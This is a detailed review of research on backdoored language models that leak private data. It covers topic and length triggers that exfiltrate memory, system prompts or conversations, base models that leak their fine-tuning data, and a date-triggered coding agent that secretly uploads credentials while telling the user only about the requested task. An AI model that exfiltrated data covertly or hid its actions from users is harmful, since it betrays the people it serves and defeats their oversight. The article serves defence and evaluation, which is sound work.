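The attack can continue past the first leak only if the server's reply reaches the model. Many agents pass their search results through a reranker, which sorts them by relevance and keeps the best. Zhang and Pei tested seven rerankers, ranking the attacker's text against a collection of 10,000 documents for each subject. Depending on the reranker, 85.2% to 91.4% of the replies designed to steer the conversation reached the top five. When the researchers added one of two filters against prompt injection, 81.2% to 86.7% still got through on average. Reranking and filtering the replies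 cannot prevent the first leak, because the data has left before the server replies.

The researchers calculated the effect of several turns from these rates and did not measure it in complete conversations. They imagined a user profile of ten facts, two of them in memory at the start, and assumed that each successful turn leaks up to two new ones. The chance that a turn succeeds is the activation rate multiplied by the chance that the reply gets through. With the stricter of the two filters this gives

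p = 0.97 × 0.812 ≈ 0.79

and with the other filter about 0.84. Five turns would then leak about 7.8 of the ten facts, compared with at most two in a single turn. An unbroken run of successes is less likely. The chance that all five turns succeed is p⁵, or between 30% and 42%.

These figures assume that the user answers every question, and Zhang and Pei present them as an upper bound. They also repeated the calculation using different probabilities that, at each turn, the user stays engaged and the trigger stays in the conversation. At 75%, five turns leaked about 5.2 facts. At 50%, they leaked about 2.6, only slightly more than the first turn could leak alone. At 25%, the estimate was 0.8, which is lower than a single leak should produce, because the calculation also reduces the chance of success on the first turn, before the user has a follow-up question to ignore.

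The estimates are less precise than their decimal places imply. The published formula stops counting at the first failed turn, and with the paper's own rates it gives 5.2 to 6.1 facts for a fully cooperative user. The figure of 7.8 is close to what the calculation gives if the attack can fail on one turn and succeed on the next. Under either calculation, several turns leak more facts than a single turn if the user keeps talking, but how many more is uncertain.

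Real users may be fairly willing to disclose personal information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people. Chatbots instructed to draw out personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones, and the most effective strategies used the social side of conversation while keeping the user's sense of risk low. These chatbots followed a system prompt and had no backdoor. The trial supports the assumption that people answer questions about themselves, but it does not show which of Zhang and Pei's percentages is right.

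### How close the test came to real use

Zhang and Pei invented the user profiles, ran the tool calls in a sandbox and kept the attacker's server in an isolated research environment, so no real personal data left their systems. They did not release the backdoored models. The base models, rerankers and filters were all software that people use, including a commercial reranker from Cohere, but the work counts as a laboratory imitation because the researchers combined them in their own test setup and did not attack a finished product. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that permission checks or differently designed tools could stop the attack in a real agent.

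The Back-Reveal researchers argue that session memory combined with unrestricted web access is common in self-hosted agents, which people run on their own machines or servers. Their experiments did not test this claim, but it is plausible. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how programs such as Ollama and vLLM let people run open-weight models locally, while frameworks such as OpenClaw connect them to tools. They say users may review each tool call at first, but switch to automatic approval once the model has proved reliable and then read only the agent's summary of its work.

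Even an attentive user may not notice the leak. Zhang and Pei point out that people usually approve a tool such as web search once, without seeing each address it will contact, and that many interfaces shorten long addresses. Haryati and Zychlinski consider such leaks easier to stop, because a company can inspect ordinary web requests in transit and block them with a list of approved sites or a monitor on tool calls.

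Both views can be right, because these controls work only if somebody has set them up. Zhang and Pei correctly object that a short list of approved sites would severely limit a general research assistant. But their attack relies on specialised models, and an assistant for dementia carers could probably manage with a few dozen medical and government sites. The operators this attacker would most want to target may also find it easiest to restrict web access.

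Zhang and Pei concede that hosted services with fixed lists of permitted connections are less exposed. These services also usually choose their own model, so an attacker could not simply get a user to load a different one. But a small company might build a service on a backdoored model from a public hub, which would put its customers at risk even though they didn't choose the model.

Hosted services also differ in how they restrict web access. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool*, Claude cannot open an address it has composed itself, and developers can limit it to approved sites. The ban on self-composed addresses would block Back-Reveal's request, because the model has to compose an address that contains the user's data. Anthropic warns that some risk remains, and Willison (2026) describes a leak of personal details from Claude's memory through a gap that the company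 has since closed.

ChatGPT's optional *Lockdown Mode*, intended for people who handle sensitive data, restricts live browsing and other outgoing connections. It does not change what the assistant remembers, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak. OpenAI designed it against prompt injection, but limiting outgoing requests should also hinder a backdoor, since the limit applies whatever caused the request.

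For self-hosted agents, Zhang and Pei recommend similar limits on outgoing connections, along with checks for private data in tool calls. They also suggest separating permissions, so that an agent cannot read a user's memory and then contact an arbitrary site without further approval. They did not test these defences against Back-Reveal. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that examines tool calls, but only against their own backdoor, so its performance against Back-Reveal is unknown.

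## MetaBackdoor: a model that reveals its instructions when the input grows long

Back-Reveal depends on users typing certain topic words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built backdoors triggered instead by the length of the input. In one experiment, the model printed its system prompt once the user's message was long enough. In another, it wrote a call to an email tool that contained the conversation.

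### How a model can carry information about length

A language model splits text into tokens and compares them with one another in a step called attention. If the model had no information about order, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would be the same input. Developers therefore add a positional encoding, a signal that depends on each token's position. Many current models use a version called RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that grows with its position. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, which is determined by the distance between the tokens.

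Two tokens in an input of T tokens can be up to T − 1 positions apart. In a long input, the model therefore compares tokens that are farther apart than any in a short one, and training can link a behaviour to these comparisons even though nobody gives the model a token count.

The researchers tested this explanation on a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The model sorted news articles by topic, and its backdoor made it answer "World" whenever the input had at least 90 tokens. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every position had no effect, and the model answered "World" 24.2% of the time, about as often as the topic occurs in the data. Doubling every position, which also doubles the distances between tokens, raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. With tripled positions, even a 30-token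 article has a largest distance of 3 × 29 = 87, close to the threshold.

The researchers also padded a 50-token article with 50 filler tokens that the model was set to ignore. The input was now 100 tokens long, but the backdoor stayed inactive. The trigger is therefore the distance between the tokens that the model compares, not the total length of the stored input.

Clean models carry information about length too. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish long inputs from short ones using the model's internal numbers at each layer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 1 at every layer of the backdoored model. In a clean model trained for the same task, the score dropped to 0.90 by layer 34. The poisoned training had kept an existing length signal at full strength up to the layers that determine the output.

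### Why a length is a different kind of trigger from a phrase

A length trigger is harder to detect or block than a trigger phrase. Defenders can block a phrase with a filter or find it in the logs, and a user who rewords a question may remove it by accident. Every input has a length, however, and a long message looks no more suspicious than a short one. An operator could refuse long messages, but that would make most assistants much less useful.

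The length trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary users write long messages and would often activate the backdoor by accident. In the system-prompt experiment, the threshold was 64 tokens, or about 50 English words. Any customer who described a problem in some detail would have seen the operator's instructions in the reply, and someone would eventually have reported it.

An attacker could set the trigger to a higher threshold, a narrow band of lengths or one exact length, and the researchers made all three work on news articles. They also built a backdoor that needed both a certain length and a code word. This makes accidental activation unlikely, but somebody has to type the word.

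Inputs a few tokens short of the threshold sometimes activate the backdoor, because neighbouring positions have similar encodings. Garbled versions of a trigger phrase had a similar effect in Microsoft's earlier research.

A related attack is triggered by the number of turns in a conversation. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) made four open-weight models answer normally for eight turns and give a fixed response from the ninth turn onwards. The attack success rate averaged 98.10%, and 99.96% of the replies on other turns were normal. This experiment leaked no data, but it shows that a tester who stops after a few messages may never reach the trigger.

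### Models, baselines and the 90 poisoned examples

The main MetaBackdoor experiments used four small open-weight models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Olmo 3. Most measurements come from having the models sort news articles, a task that makes it easy to check whether a model gave the attacker's label.

Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini gave that label on every triggered input, for all three forms of trigger. Gemma 3 did so on 96.88% of inputs when the trigger was an exact length and on 99.49% when it was a threshold. A Gemma model without the backdoor gave the same label 25% of the time, so the attack added about 72 to 74 percentage points.

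Gemma's accuracy on untriggered articles was 91.01% with the exact-length backdoor, compared with 91.68% for the clean model. Accuracy fell more on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, by about 5.6 points, which someone comparing the model with a clean version might notice. The attack's success rate was close to 100% for Gemma models of every size tested, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

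The researchers normally used 300 poisoned examples alongside 3,000 clean ones. With 90 poisoned examples, attack success still averaged 91.43%. The researchers conclude that an attacker needs "only minimal influence over the data supply chain".

That conclusion is reasonable for small fine-tuning sets. In a set of the size usually used in these experiments, 90 examples are about 3% of the data. That share would be much harder to reach in a large collection. Large collections also contain many long inputs with normal answers, which work against the backdoor. When the researchers added 100 such examples, success fell to 78.12% for the exact-length trigger but stayed at 94.90% for the threshold trigger.

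The figure of 90 examples also comes from the news-sorting attack, not from either of the leaks. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives the number without this distinction, so a reader could think that stealing a system prompt takes 90 examples.

### The leaked system prompt

For the first leak, the researchers trained a model on coding tasks and used ten common system prompts in the poisoned examples. They then tested it with prompts it had not seen in training. A trial counted as a success only if the reply contained the exact prompt.

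At 60 tokens, four below the threshold, the model leaked its prompt in 15% of trials. The rate was 95% at 66 tokens and 100% at 67. Whenever the model started to reveal its prompt, it copied the text correctly. The reported rates are all multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 trials at each length, and the true rate at 67 tokens could be below 100%.

A model might also produce a plausible prompt by guessing, since many companies use similar wording. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the system prompt with random letters and digits. The model copied these less reliably, but it still succeeded at a high rate when the input was longer than the threshold. This showed that it had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given. If a company downloaded such a model and wrote a private prompt for it, the model could leak that prompt even though the attacker had never seen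 it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored model on news sorting, a task unrelated to the leak. Its accuracy reached 91.55%, close to the 91.68% of a model trained from a clean start, but long inputs still made it leak the prompt about 40% of the time. As with the traffic signs in BadNets, retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it. The researchers tested only one round of training on one task, so the result doesn't show how much of the backdoor would survive longer or more varied training.

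The leaked prompt appears in the reply, which only the person using the service can read. An attacker therefore has to use the service or have an accomplice do so. A customer who happens to write a long message sees the prompt, but nothing is sent to the attacker.

### What a system prompt is worth

Anyone who can use a service can try to extract its prompt, even without a backdoor. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction. *Just Ask* (2026) describes how coding agents extracted prompts from leading models and concludes that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology".

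A backdoor would mainly help an attacker whose target resists those methods. The request can be an ordinary long question, so a filter that looks for attempts to extract the prompt would not flag it. But the attacker must first get the operator to install the backdoored model, and a few well-chosen questions might reveal the prompt with much less work.

What an attacker gains from a leaked system prompt depends on what the operator put in it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security non-profit, tells developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should never contain passwords or other credentials. If developers follow this advice, a leak doesn't give the attacker access to anything.

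Such a prompt can still have some commercial value. Help Net Security points out that companies put effort into writing their prompts, which may contain business rules and references to internal systems. A competitor could copy the wording, and an attacker could learn which tools the assistant has and which requests it refuses. That would help the attacker prepare another attack, but it is much less serious than the loss of customer records. The leak could do far more damage if the operator had put an access key in the prompt, against OWASP's advice.

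### The conversation in an email call

In the second leak, the payload was a call to an email tool, with the conversation as the body of the email. The researchers call this a "time bomb". The input includes the earlier messages, so it grows as the conversation continues and can cross the threshold without the user writing a long message or mentioning any particular subject.

The researchers simulated conversations with a harmless user and grouped the trials by length.

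| Length of conversation | Trials | Email call produced | Body judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The reported 75% is therefore 24 trials out of 32, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 87%. The difference between short and long conversations is far too large to be chance, but the success rate is less precise here than in the experiments on news articles.

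The standard for a correct leak was also fairly lenient. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email's body matched the real conversation. Thirty tokens are about 4% of a 700-token conversation, and the score does not show whether the model copied the rest correctly.

The experiment also does not show that any message was sent. The researchers scored the text of the call and did not assume that a harness would carry it out. The Back-Reveal researchers, by contrast, ran their agent's calls. In Matsuoka's terms, MetaBackdoor's test covers the secret and the trigger, but not the authority to act, the route out or the recipient.

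In a real agent, the call would work only if the harness accepted its format and had a tool that could email strangers without the user's approval. Some agents probably meet these conditions, since sending email is a common task for an assistant. In such an agent, this leak would be more useful to an attacker than the stolen prompt, because the attacker would receive the message without having to use the service.

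### Proof of concept and business risk

The researchers describe the email experiment as a "strong proof of concept", not "a guaranteed exfiltration pipeline". They add that its practical effect depends on the model, the tools, the rules for carrying out tool calls and users' conversations. They tested only open-weight models, using public datasets in a controlled setting, and did not target any commercial system.

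Help Net Security lists the same experiment as one of "three business risks", under the heading of autonomous data exfiltration. It warns that a compromised model connected to company tools could send out customer data or internal documents without anyone typing anything suspicious. It calls the email call fake and repeats the researchers' main caveat, so it doesn't claim that a theft took place. But a reader who remembers only "exfiltration" and "75%" would be misled, because 75% is how often the model wrote a suitable call.

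The article's advice is sounder than its heading. It recommends that a person confirm an agent's actions, which would give the user a chance to stop an unexpected email if the confirmation screen showed its recipient and text.

### Testing for a length trigger

The researchers tried three existing backdoor defences, and none detected their attack reliably, though they do not claim that length triggers are undetectable. A tester who knows about them can ask the same question in short and long forms and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Help Net Security suggests comparing inputs of 500 and 5,000 tokens. This makes it easy to find a trigger that activates above a certain length, if the tests go far enough past that length. Finding one that activates only at an exact length would require many more trials.

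Scanners that search a model for trigger phrases are less suited to detecting this backdoor. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, scores suspicious pieces and returns a list of possible triggers. An input length can't appear on such a list. The scanner might still recover some of the poisoned examples, which could alert an investigator who read them.

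Another approach, used in *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026), is to monitor the model's output. *SpecGuard* relies on a technique that many services already run for speed, in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the small model is clean, the main model usually rejects many more proposals once its backdoor activates. The detector scored between 0.929 and 0.974 on four types of backdoor, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.572 when the backdoor made the model subtly promote a brand, because the answers stayed close to what a clean model would write.

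A model that suddenly prints its system prompt departs much further from a normal answer, so SpecGuard might well detect it. But none of the four backdoors in the experiment had a length trigger, even though four of the five MetaBackdoor researchers also worked on SpecGuard.

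## Base models built to reveal the data later used to fine-tune them

MetaBackdoor leaks text from the model's current input, but a backdoor can also leak the private examples a company used to fine-tune the model. The attacker publishes a base model, a general model meant for others to adapt. A company downloads it, fine-tunes it on its own records and puts the result to use. The attacker then recovers some of those records from the finished model. This works even if the model has no tools and the company trains it on machines with no internet connection, because the data leaves later, in the weights or in the model's answers.

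Fine-tuning data can be sensitive. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian investigation of OpenAI that found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) set some of a base model's weights so that fine-tuning copies training examples into them, and the attacker reads the examples from the fine-tuned weights. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a base model to repeat its training questions on request, so that after fine-tuning, the attacker can prompt the model for the questions used to fine-tune it.

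### How a training step can store an example

A neural network consists of many small units. A linear unit takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with one more number, the bias b. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero:

h = ReLU(w·x + b)

During training, the computer measures the network's error on an example, called the loss L. It then works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Let g stand for the effect of the unit's output h on the loss. If the unit is active, meaning that h is above zero, its gradients are

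∂L/∂w = g·x and ∂L/∂b = g

The gradient of the weights is therefore the input multiplied by g, and dividing it by the gradient of the bias gives the input exactly. If the unit is inactive, both gradients are zero and the step leaves the unit unchanged.

Suppose the attacker publishes a unit with weights (1, 2, 1) and bias −2, and one of the company's private examples is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2.5, so h is 0.5 and the unit is active. If g is 20 and the step size is 0.1, the training step subtracts 2 × (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) from the weights and 2 from the bias. The unit now has weights (0.6, 0.2, 0) and bias −4. The attacker knows the starting values and so can calculate the changes, which are (−0.4, −1.8, −1.0) for the weights and −2 for the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the private example.

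The same step also switches the unit off. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the weighted sum can now reach at most 0.8, but the unit activates only above 4. Later training steps therefore don't change the unit's weights, and the example stays in them until training ends. Feng and Tramèr call this a data trap. Earlier attacks used the same division but required the attacker to watch individual training steps, whereas the data trap requires only the finished weights.

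A trap fails if g is negative, because the training step then makes the unit more active and later examples overwrite the first. In Feng and Tramèr's design, this happens when the network correctly predicts the example's class while the trap is active, which occurs about one time in ten if there are ten classes. With 64 traps, the attacker can therefore expect to recover at most about 58 examples. A trap can also capture two examples at once if the computer processes them in the same step, which leaves the attacker with a blend of both.

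To avoid blends, the attacker must set each trap so that few examples activate it, which requires a rough idea of what the private data looks like. The researchers set their traps using the fine-tuning data itself, though loosely enough that about ten examples could activate each one. A real attacker would have to use similar public data and might do worse.

### Images and short questions recovered from classifiers

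Feng and Tramèr first tested the traps on a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Most of the images they recovered looked the same as the originals. They then altered two larger pretrained models, ViT, which classifies images, and BERT, an older text model that they used to sort questions by topic. Neither model writes text, so these results do not concern chatbots.

BERT processes a sentence as separate tokens, so simple traps would have collected words from many sentences. The researchers therefore built groups of traps that activate together, with one trap for each position in the sentence. From a BERT model fine-tuned on 5,452 short questions, they recovered some questions almost perfectly, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?"

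The paper reports that the attack recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples but does not give their share of the whole dataset. For BERT, it lists 16 recovered sentences when the victim adds the final layer and 32 when the attacker controls that layer too, though some are garbled. Even if all 32 were complete, they would be only 0.6% of the data. A leak that small could still be a serious breach if the records were medical.

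The traps also made the models less accurate. The altered ViT classified 82.6% of test images correctly on one dataset, compared with 95.0% for the original. A company comparing several base models would probably have chosen another. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting with a larger model, but they did not test this. Fine-tuning could also fail completely when a trap did not switch off, and the reported results come from runs without this failure.

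Many companies fine-tune in ways the experiments did not cover. The researchers updated all the weights, whereas a popular and cheaper method called LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also used a simple rule for each training step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Efficiency to Leakage* that language models are usually trained with rules such as Adam, which combine gradients from many steps and so mix the examples together.

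The attacker also needs the finished weights, which a company releases when it publishes its fine-tuned model but not when it only offers the model as a service. Feng and Tramèr did recover a complete image using only queries, fewer than 10,000 of them, but only from the small image network. They also had to send it any numbers they liked and read its numerical output, which an ordinary chat service does not allow.

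An attacker who can only query the model can still carry out a more limited attack called membership inference, which establishes whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. If the data came from an addiction clinic, a positive result would reveal that someone had been a patient there. Feng and Tramèr designed a backdoor that lets an attacker determine this with certainty for one chosen record.

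In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered base models to make membership inference more accurate, including for language models that write text. They recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A checksum would expose a tampered copy of a well-known model but would not help if the original publisher had planted the backdoor.

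### What differential privacy limits

A data trap works because a single example can change certain weights a great deal. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that influence. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When the privacy budget ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the example. The number δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

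The usual way to train a model under this limit, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every step. In the numerical example above, a cap of 1 would reduce the change in the bias from 2 to less than 0.07. The unit would stay active, so later examples would mix with the first, and the noise would obscure what remained of it.

Feng and Tramèr tested the membership backdoor, rather than their traps, against DP-SGD and found that it leaks nearly the theoretical maximum. Researchers had widely assumed that a real attacker, who sees only the finished model, would learn much less than that, so some had accepted privacy budgets above 8. The backdoor deliberately creates the worst case by making one chosen record change weights that no other record affects.

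For an image classifier, the leak came to 64% of the privacy budget when the budget (ε) was 1, and 72% when it was 8. The researchers calculated these figures from the backdoor's design, assuming it worked perfectly, rather than by counting successful attacks. They estimated that the real backdoor was about 97% as effective as a perfect one.

Because ε is an exponent, 72% of the budget is further below the limit than it sounds. With a budget of 8, the presence of one record can make some outcomes about 3,000 times more likely, and 72% of that budget corresponds to a factor of about 320. Either factor would let an attacker be almost certain in many cases whether the record was present, whereas a budget of 1 allows a factor of only 2.7. Differential privacy still holds for a backdoored model, but a company that does not trust its base model should not count on the real leak being much smaller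 than the budget allows.

### A base model trained to repeat its training questions

Zhang and colleagues' attack works on language models that write text, and the attacker needs only to send questions and read the answers. Fine-tuning data for an assistant usually pairs users' queries with good responses, and the attack recovers the queries. Zhang and colleagues consider these the more valuable half, because anyone with the queries can get new responses from a strong model. If the company fine-tuned on its customers' messages, the queries could also expose private conversations, as in Back-Reveal, but long after they took place.

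Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a trigger, which is a request that names an opening word. The model learns to reply with a training query that begins with that word, or to say that it has seen no such query. At this stage it can repeat only the attacker's own data. After the company fine-tunes the model, the same request produces the company's queries.

The backdoor carries over because ordinary fine-tuning often teaches a model to predict users' queries as well as the responses. The model therefore learns what those queries look like, although it normally doesn't write them. The backdoor makes the model use this knowledge to write queries when it sees the trigger, and fine-tuning keeps the knowledge up to date.

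The researchers checked this explanation by comparing the words the models produced after "Please" with the words that followed it in the queries the model had learned. Their measure of the difference is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.61 for a model without the backdoor and 0.11 for one with it.

They tested the attack on four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general instructions, and separately on 5,000 from a finance dataset. Almost none of these queries had appeared in the attacker's data. The researchers then asked the models for queries starting with opening words that occurred in the fine-tuning data, and scored how much of each answer matched a real query from the first token onwards. An exact copy scores 100%, and a 20-token answer that shares only its first ten tokens with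 a 20-token query scores 50%. The table shows the average score for the best of ten answers.

| Model | Dolly, no backdoor | Dolly, backdoor | Finance, no backdoor | Finance, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

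A real attacker would have to guess the opening words, but the 50 most common ones in public datasets covered 88.5% of the Dolly queries and 96.4% of the finance queries. With guessed words, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. When the researchers assumed the attacker knew every opening word and its frequency, the attack recovered 94.9% from the largest model.

These are the best results, and they took many requests. The 76.3% figure required 100,000 answers, 2,000 for each of 50 opening words. The 94.9% figure required a million, 200 for each training query. A commercial service might charge for these requests, limit them or notice the pattern. With 15,000 answers, the attack recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with less than 10% from a model without the backdoor.

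The attacker also has to tell real queries from invented ones. Memorised queries tend to appear repeatedly, which helps, but many answers are only partly correct. For the same Qwen model, the ten answers scored 29.8% on average, less than half the best answer's score.

The backdoor changed the models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by no more than one percentage point. A company would therefore have less reason to reject such a model than one with data traps. Zhang and colleagues also showed that an attacker could add a second backdoor to recognise services that use the model without saying so. This backdoor produced the expected reply in 99% of trials with one fine-tuned model and 81% with another.

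### Conditions that weaken the attack

The company can weaken the attack by fine-tuning the model to predict only the responses, so that it doesn't memorise the queries. In a test with the Qwen model and Dolly, this change reduced the best-of-ten score from 63.5% to 14.3%, lower than the score of a clean model fine-tuned the usual way.

The paper's abstract concludes that none of the defences it studied was satisfactory. The paper treats training on the queries as a requirement of the attack, and doesn't count leaving them out as a defence. For companies that can train on responses alone, doing so looks like the most practical protection in the paper. It doesn't stop the model from memorising the responses, however, and companies may not know that the popular training library used in the experiments includes the queries by default.

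Other common practices made less difference. LoRA had almost no effect on the leak from Qwen and reduced the score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 81.5% to 72.0%. Storing the finished weights at lower precision did not reduce the leak. Longer fine-tuning increased it, because the model memorised the queries better. Adding safety examples made Llama refuse more often, but the attacker could ask again. A company could test a base model by asking it to repeat its training data, but the researchers found that an attacker can evade this test.

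Training with differential privacy (DP-SGD) stopped the attack but made the model much less accurate. The researchers tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The average answer matched 50.9% of a real query without protection and about 1% with DP-SGD, at privacy budgets of both 4 and 100. Accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training took about one and a half times as much memory and time.

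This result need not contradict Feng and Tramèr's warning about loose budgets, even though a budget of 100 guarantees practically nothing. Their membership backdoor concentrates the whole leak on one chosen record, while Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on ordinary memorisation, which fairly little noise seems to disrupt. The protected models had learned very little mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether a company could block the attack and still have a useful model.

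### Extensions and limits reported in 2026

Li and colleagues tried Zhang and colleagues' attack on secrets such as access keys, and it recovered none in any of three tasks. The attack works best on natural sentences with predictable openings, but a key is a random string that may appear only once. The scoring may explain part of the failure, because Li and colleagues counted a secret as stolen only if the model also gave a check code, which their own attack adds.

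The attack by Li and colleagues recovered more than 98% of the secrets in the main tests, but it relied on malicious code supplied with the model. During fine-tuning, the code found the secrets and made the model memorise them, so the attacker could later retrieve them by querying the finished service. This makes the attack more like the malicious files on Hugging Face than a backdoor in the weights. They report that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generating models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model, and they advise companies not to trust such code by default.

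They also tested differential privacy. With a privacy budget of 4, it reduced their attack's success to zero but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They warn that malicious code could switch the protection off.

Shi and colleagues extended the data trap to models that write text, including versions of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. They reconstructed text similar in meaning to 59% to 79% of the training examples, a looser standard than the word-for-word copies that Zhang and colleagues counted. Their design also worked with the Adam optimizer, because it ensures that each trap changes only once.

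However, the attacker in their experiment has more control than the publisher of a base model. Several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data, and the attacker runs the server that sends out the model and collects the combined changes to its weights. A company that downloads a model and trains it alone sends no such updates. *MineGrad* (2026) describes another way to recover fine-tuning data, which involves tampering with both the base model and the added LoRA weights. It calls for defences that users can verify.

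### Commercial services and published models

Feng and Tramèr tested only models that they had altered and fine-tuned themselves, on public datasets, as did Zhang and colleagues. Neither paper reports an attack on a commercial fine-tuning service or a backdoor of this kind in a model that someone else had published. Both studies count as laboratory imitations, although companies use the same base models and much of the same training software.

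On many commercial services, customers upload their data to fine-tune the provider's own model, so the provider would not need a backdoor to get the data. An outside attacker could benefit only if the service also offered other publishers' models and a customer chose the backdoored one. If the service kept the fine-tuned weights to itself, the attacker could not read a data trap but could still try Zhang and colleagues' attack on any assistant open to the public. To attack an assistant that only the customer's employees could use, the attacker would need an accomplice among them.

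## Credential theft by backdoored coding agents

A backdoored coding agent could steal credentials on the first day a company uses it, because coding agents run commands on developers' computers, which usually hold passwords, access keys and other credentials. An attacker who wants a company's fine-tuning data has to wait until the company has trained its model and let outsiders use it. Leaking a few dozen characters can also do more damage than leaking many pages of text, since anyone with a company's cloud key can log in to its servers from elsewhere until somebody cancels the key.

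In most experiments of this kind, the backdoored model sends the credentials out while it does the user's work. In a slower version of the attack, the model writes code with a flaw that lets an attacker in once the developer deploys it.

### A leak that starts in 2026

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant whose trigger is the year in its system prompt. If the year is from 2015 to 2025, the model does what the user asks. If it is 2026, the model does the same work but adds a second tool call, which uploads the computer's environment variables to online storage that the attacker controls. Environment variables are named settings that the operating system passes to each program, and developers often keep access keys in them.

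In the paper's example, a user asks the model to undo the last change recorded in a project's history without losing the edits. The model writes the correct command, adds the upload, and tells the user only that it has undone the change.

The researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They had GPT-5 write 1,000 questions about routine programming tasks for training and 100 for testing. They ran the test at 21 temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. On average, the backdoored model produced the malicious call in 99.6% of trials dated 2026 and in 0.7% of trials with earlier dates. It mentioned the upload in 0.16% of its replies. An unaltered Qwen3 with the same call in its conversation described it more than 90% of the time at low temperatures.

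These averages seem to be based on only 89 of the 100 questions at each temperature, since nearly all the detailed results are multiples of 1/89. The model produced the call every time at the eight lowest temperatures, but 89 successes out of 89 are compatible with a true rate of about 96%. The worst result, 97.8%, corresponds to two failures.

The false triggers are harder to interpret. They occurred mainly at the lowest temperatures and peaked at 2.2%, or two of 89 calls. A model at a low temperature gives nearly the same answer each time, so one or two awkward questions could have caused most of them. The paper instead presents this pattern as evidence that the behaviour is deeply embedded in the model.

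Even at a rate of 0.7%, a developer who made 20 requests a day would set off an upload about once every seven working days, long before the planned date. Each upload would give the attacker the credentials early, but would also give the developer a chance to notice.

The researchers counted a trial as a success if the model wrote the call correctly, so the result does not show that a secret reached anyone. They also acknowledge that they tested one tool and one kind of theft, using artificial requests, which may be tidier than what real developers type.

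### Dates as triggers

A language model has no clock, so a date can trigger the backdoor only if the harness or the operator includes it in the model's input. If the harness does this automatically, the backdoor can activate in every copy of the model in use at about the same time, and neither the attacker nor the user has to do anything more.

The delay also gives users time to start approving tool calls automatically. However, the attacker has less control, because a date trigger can't target a single victim.

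A tester who suspects a date trigger can put future years in the system prompt and repeat the same requests. This takes fairly few trials because there are far fewer plausible years than plausible phrases. A backdoor set for a single day would take many more trials to find, but it would also give the attacker less time to collect anything.

The trigger in Sleeper Cell is the year 2026, which had already begun when the paper came out that March. Someone who downloaded such a model that month and gave it the correct date would have activated the backdoor in the first session, so a real attacker would have picked a later year. Sleeper Cell compared 2026 only with earlier years, so it doesn't show whether the uploads would continue in 2027.

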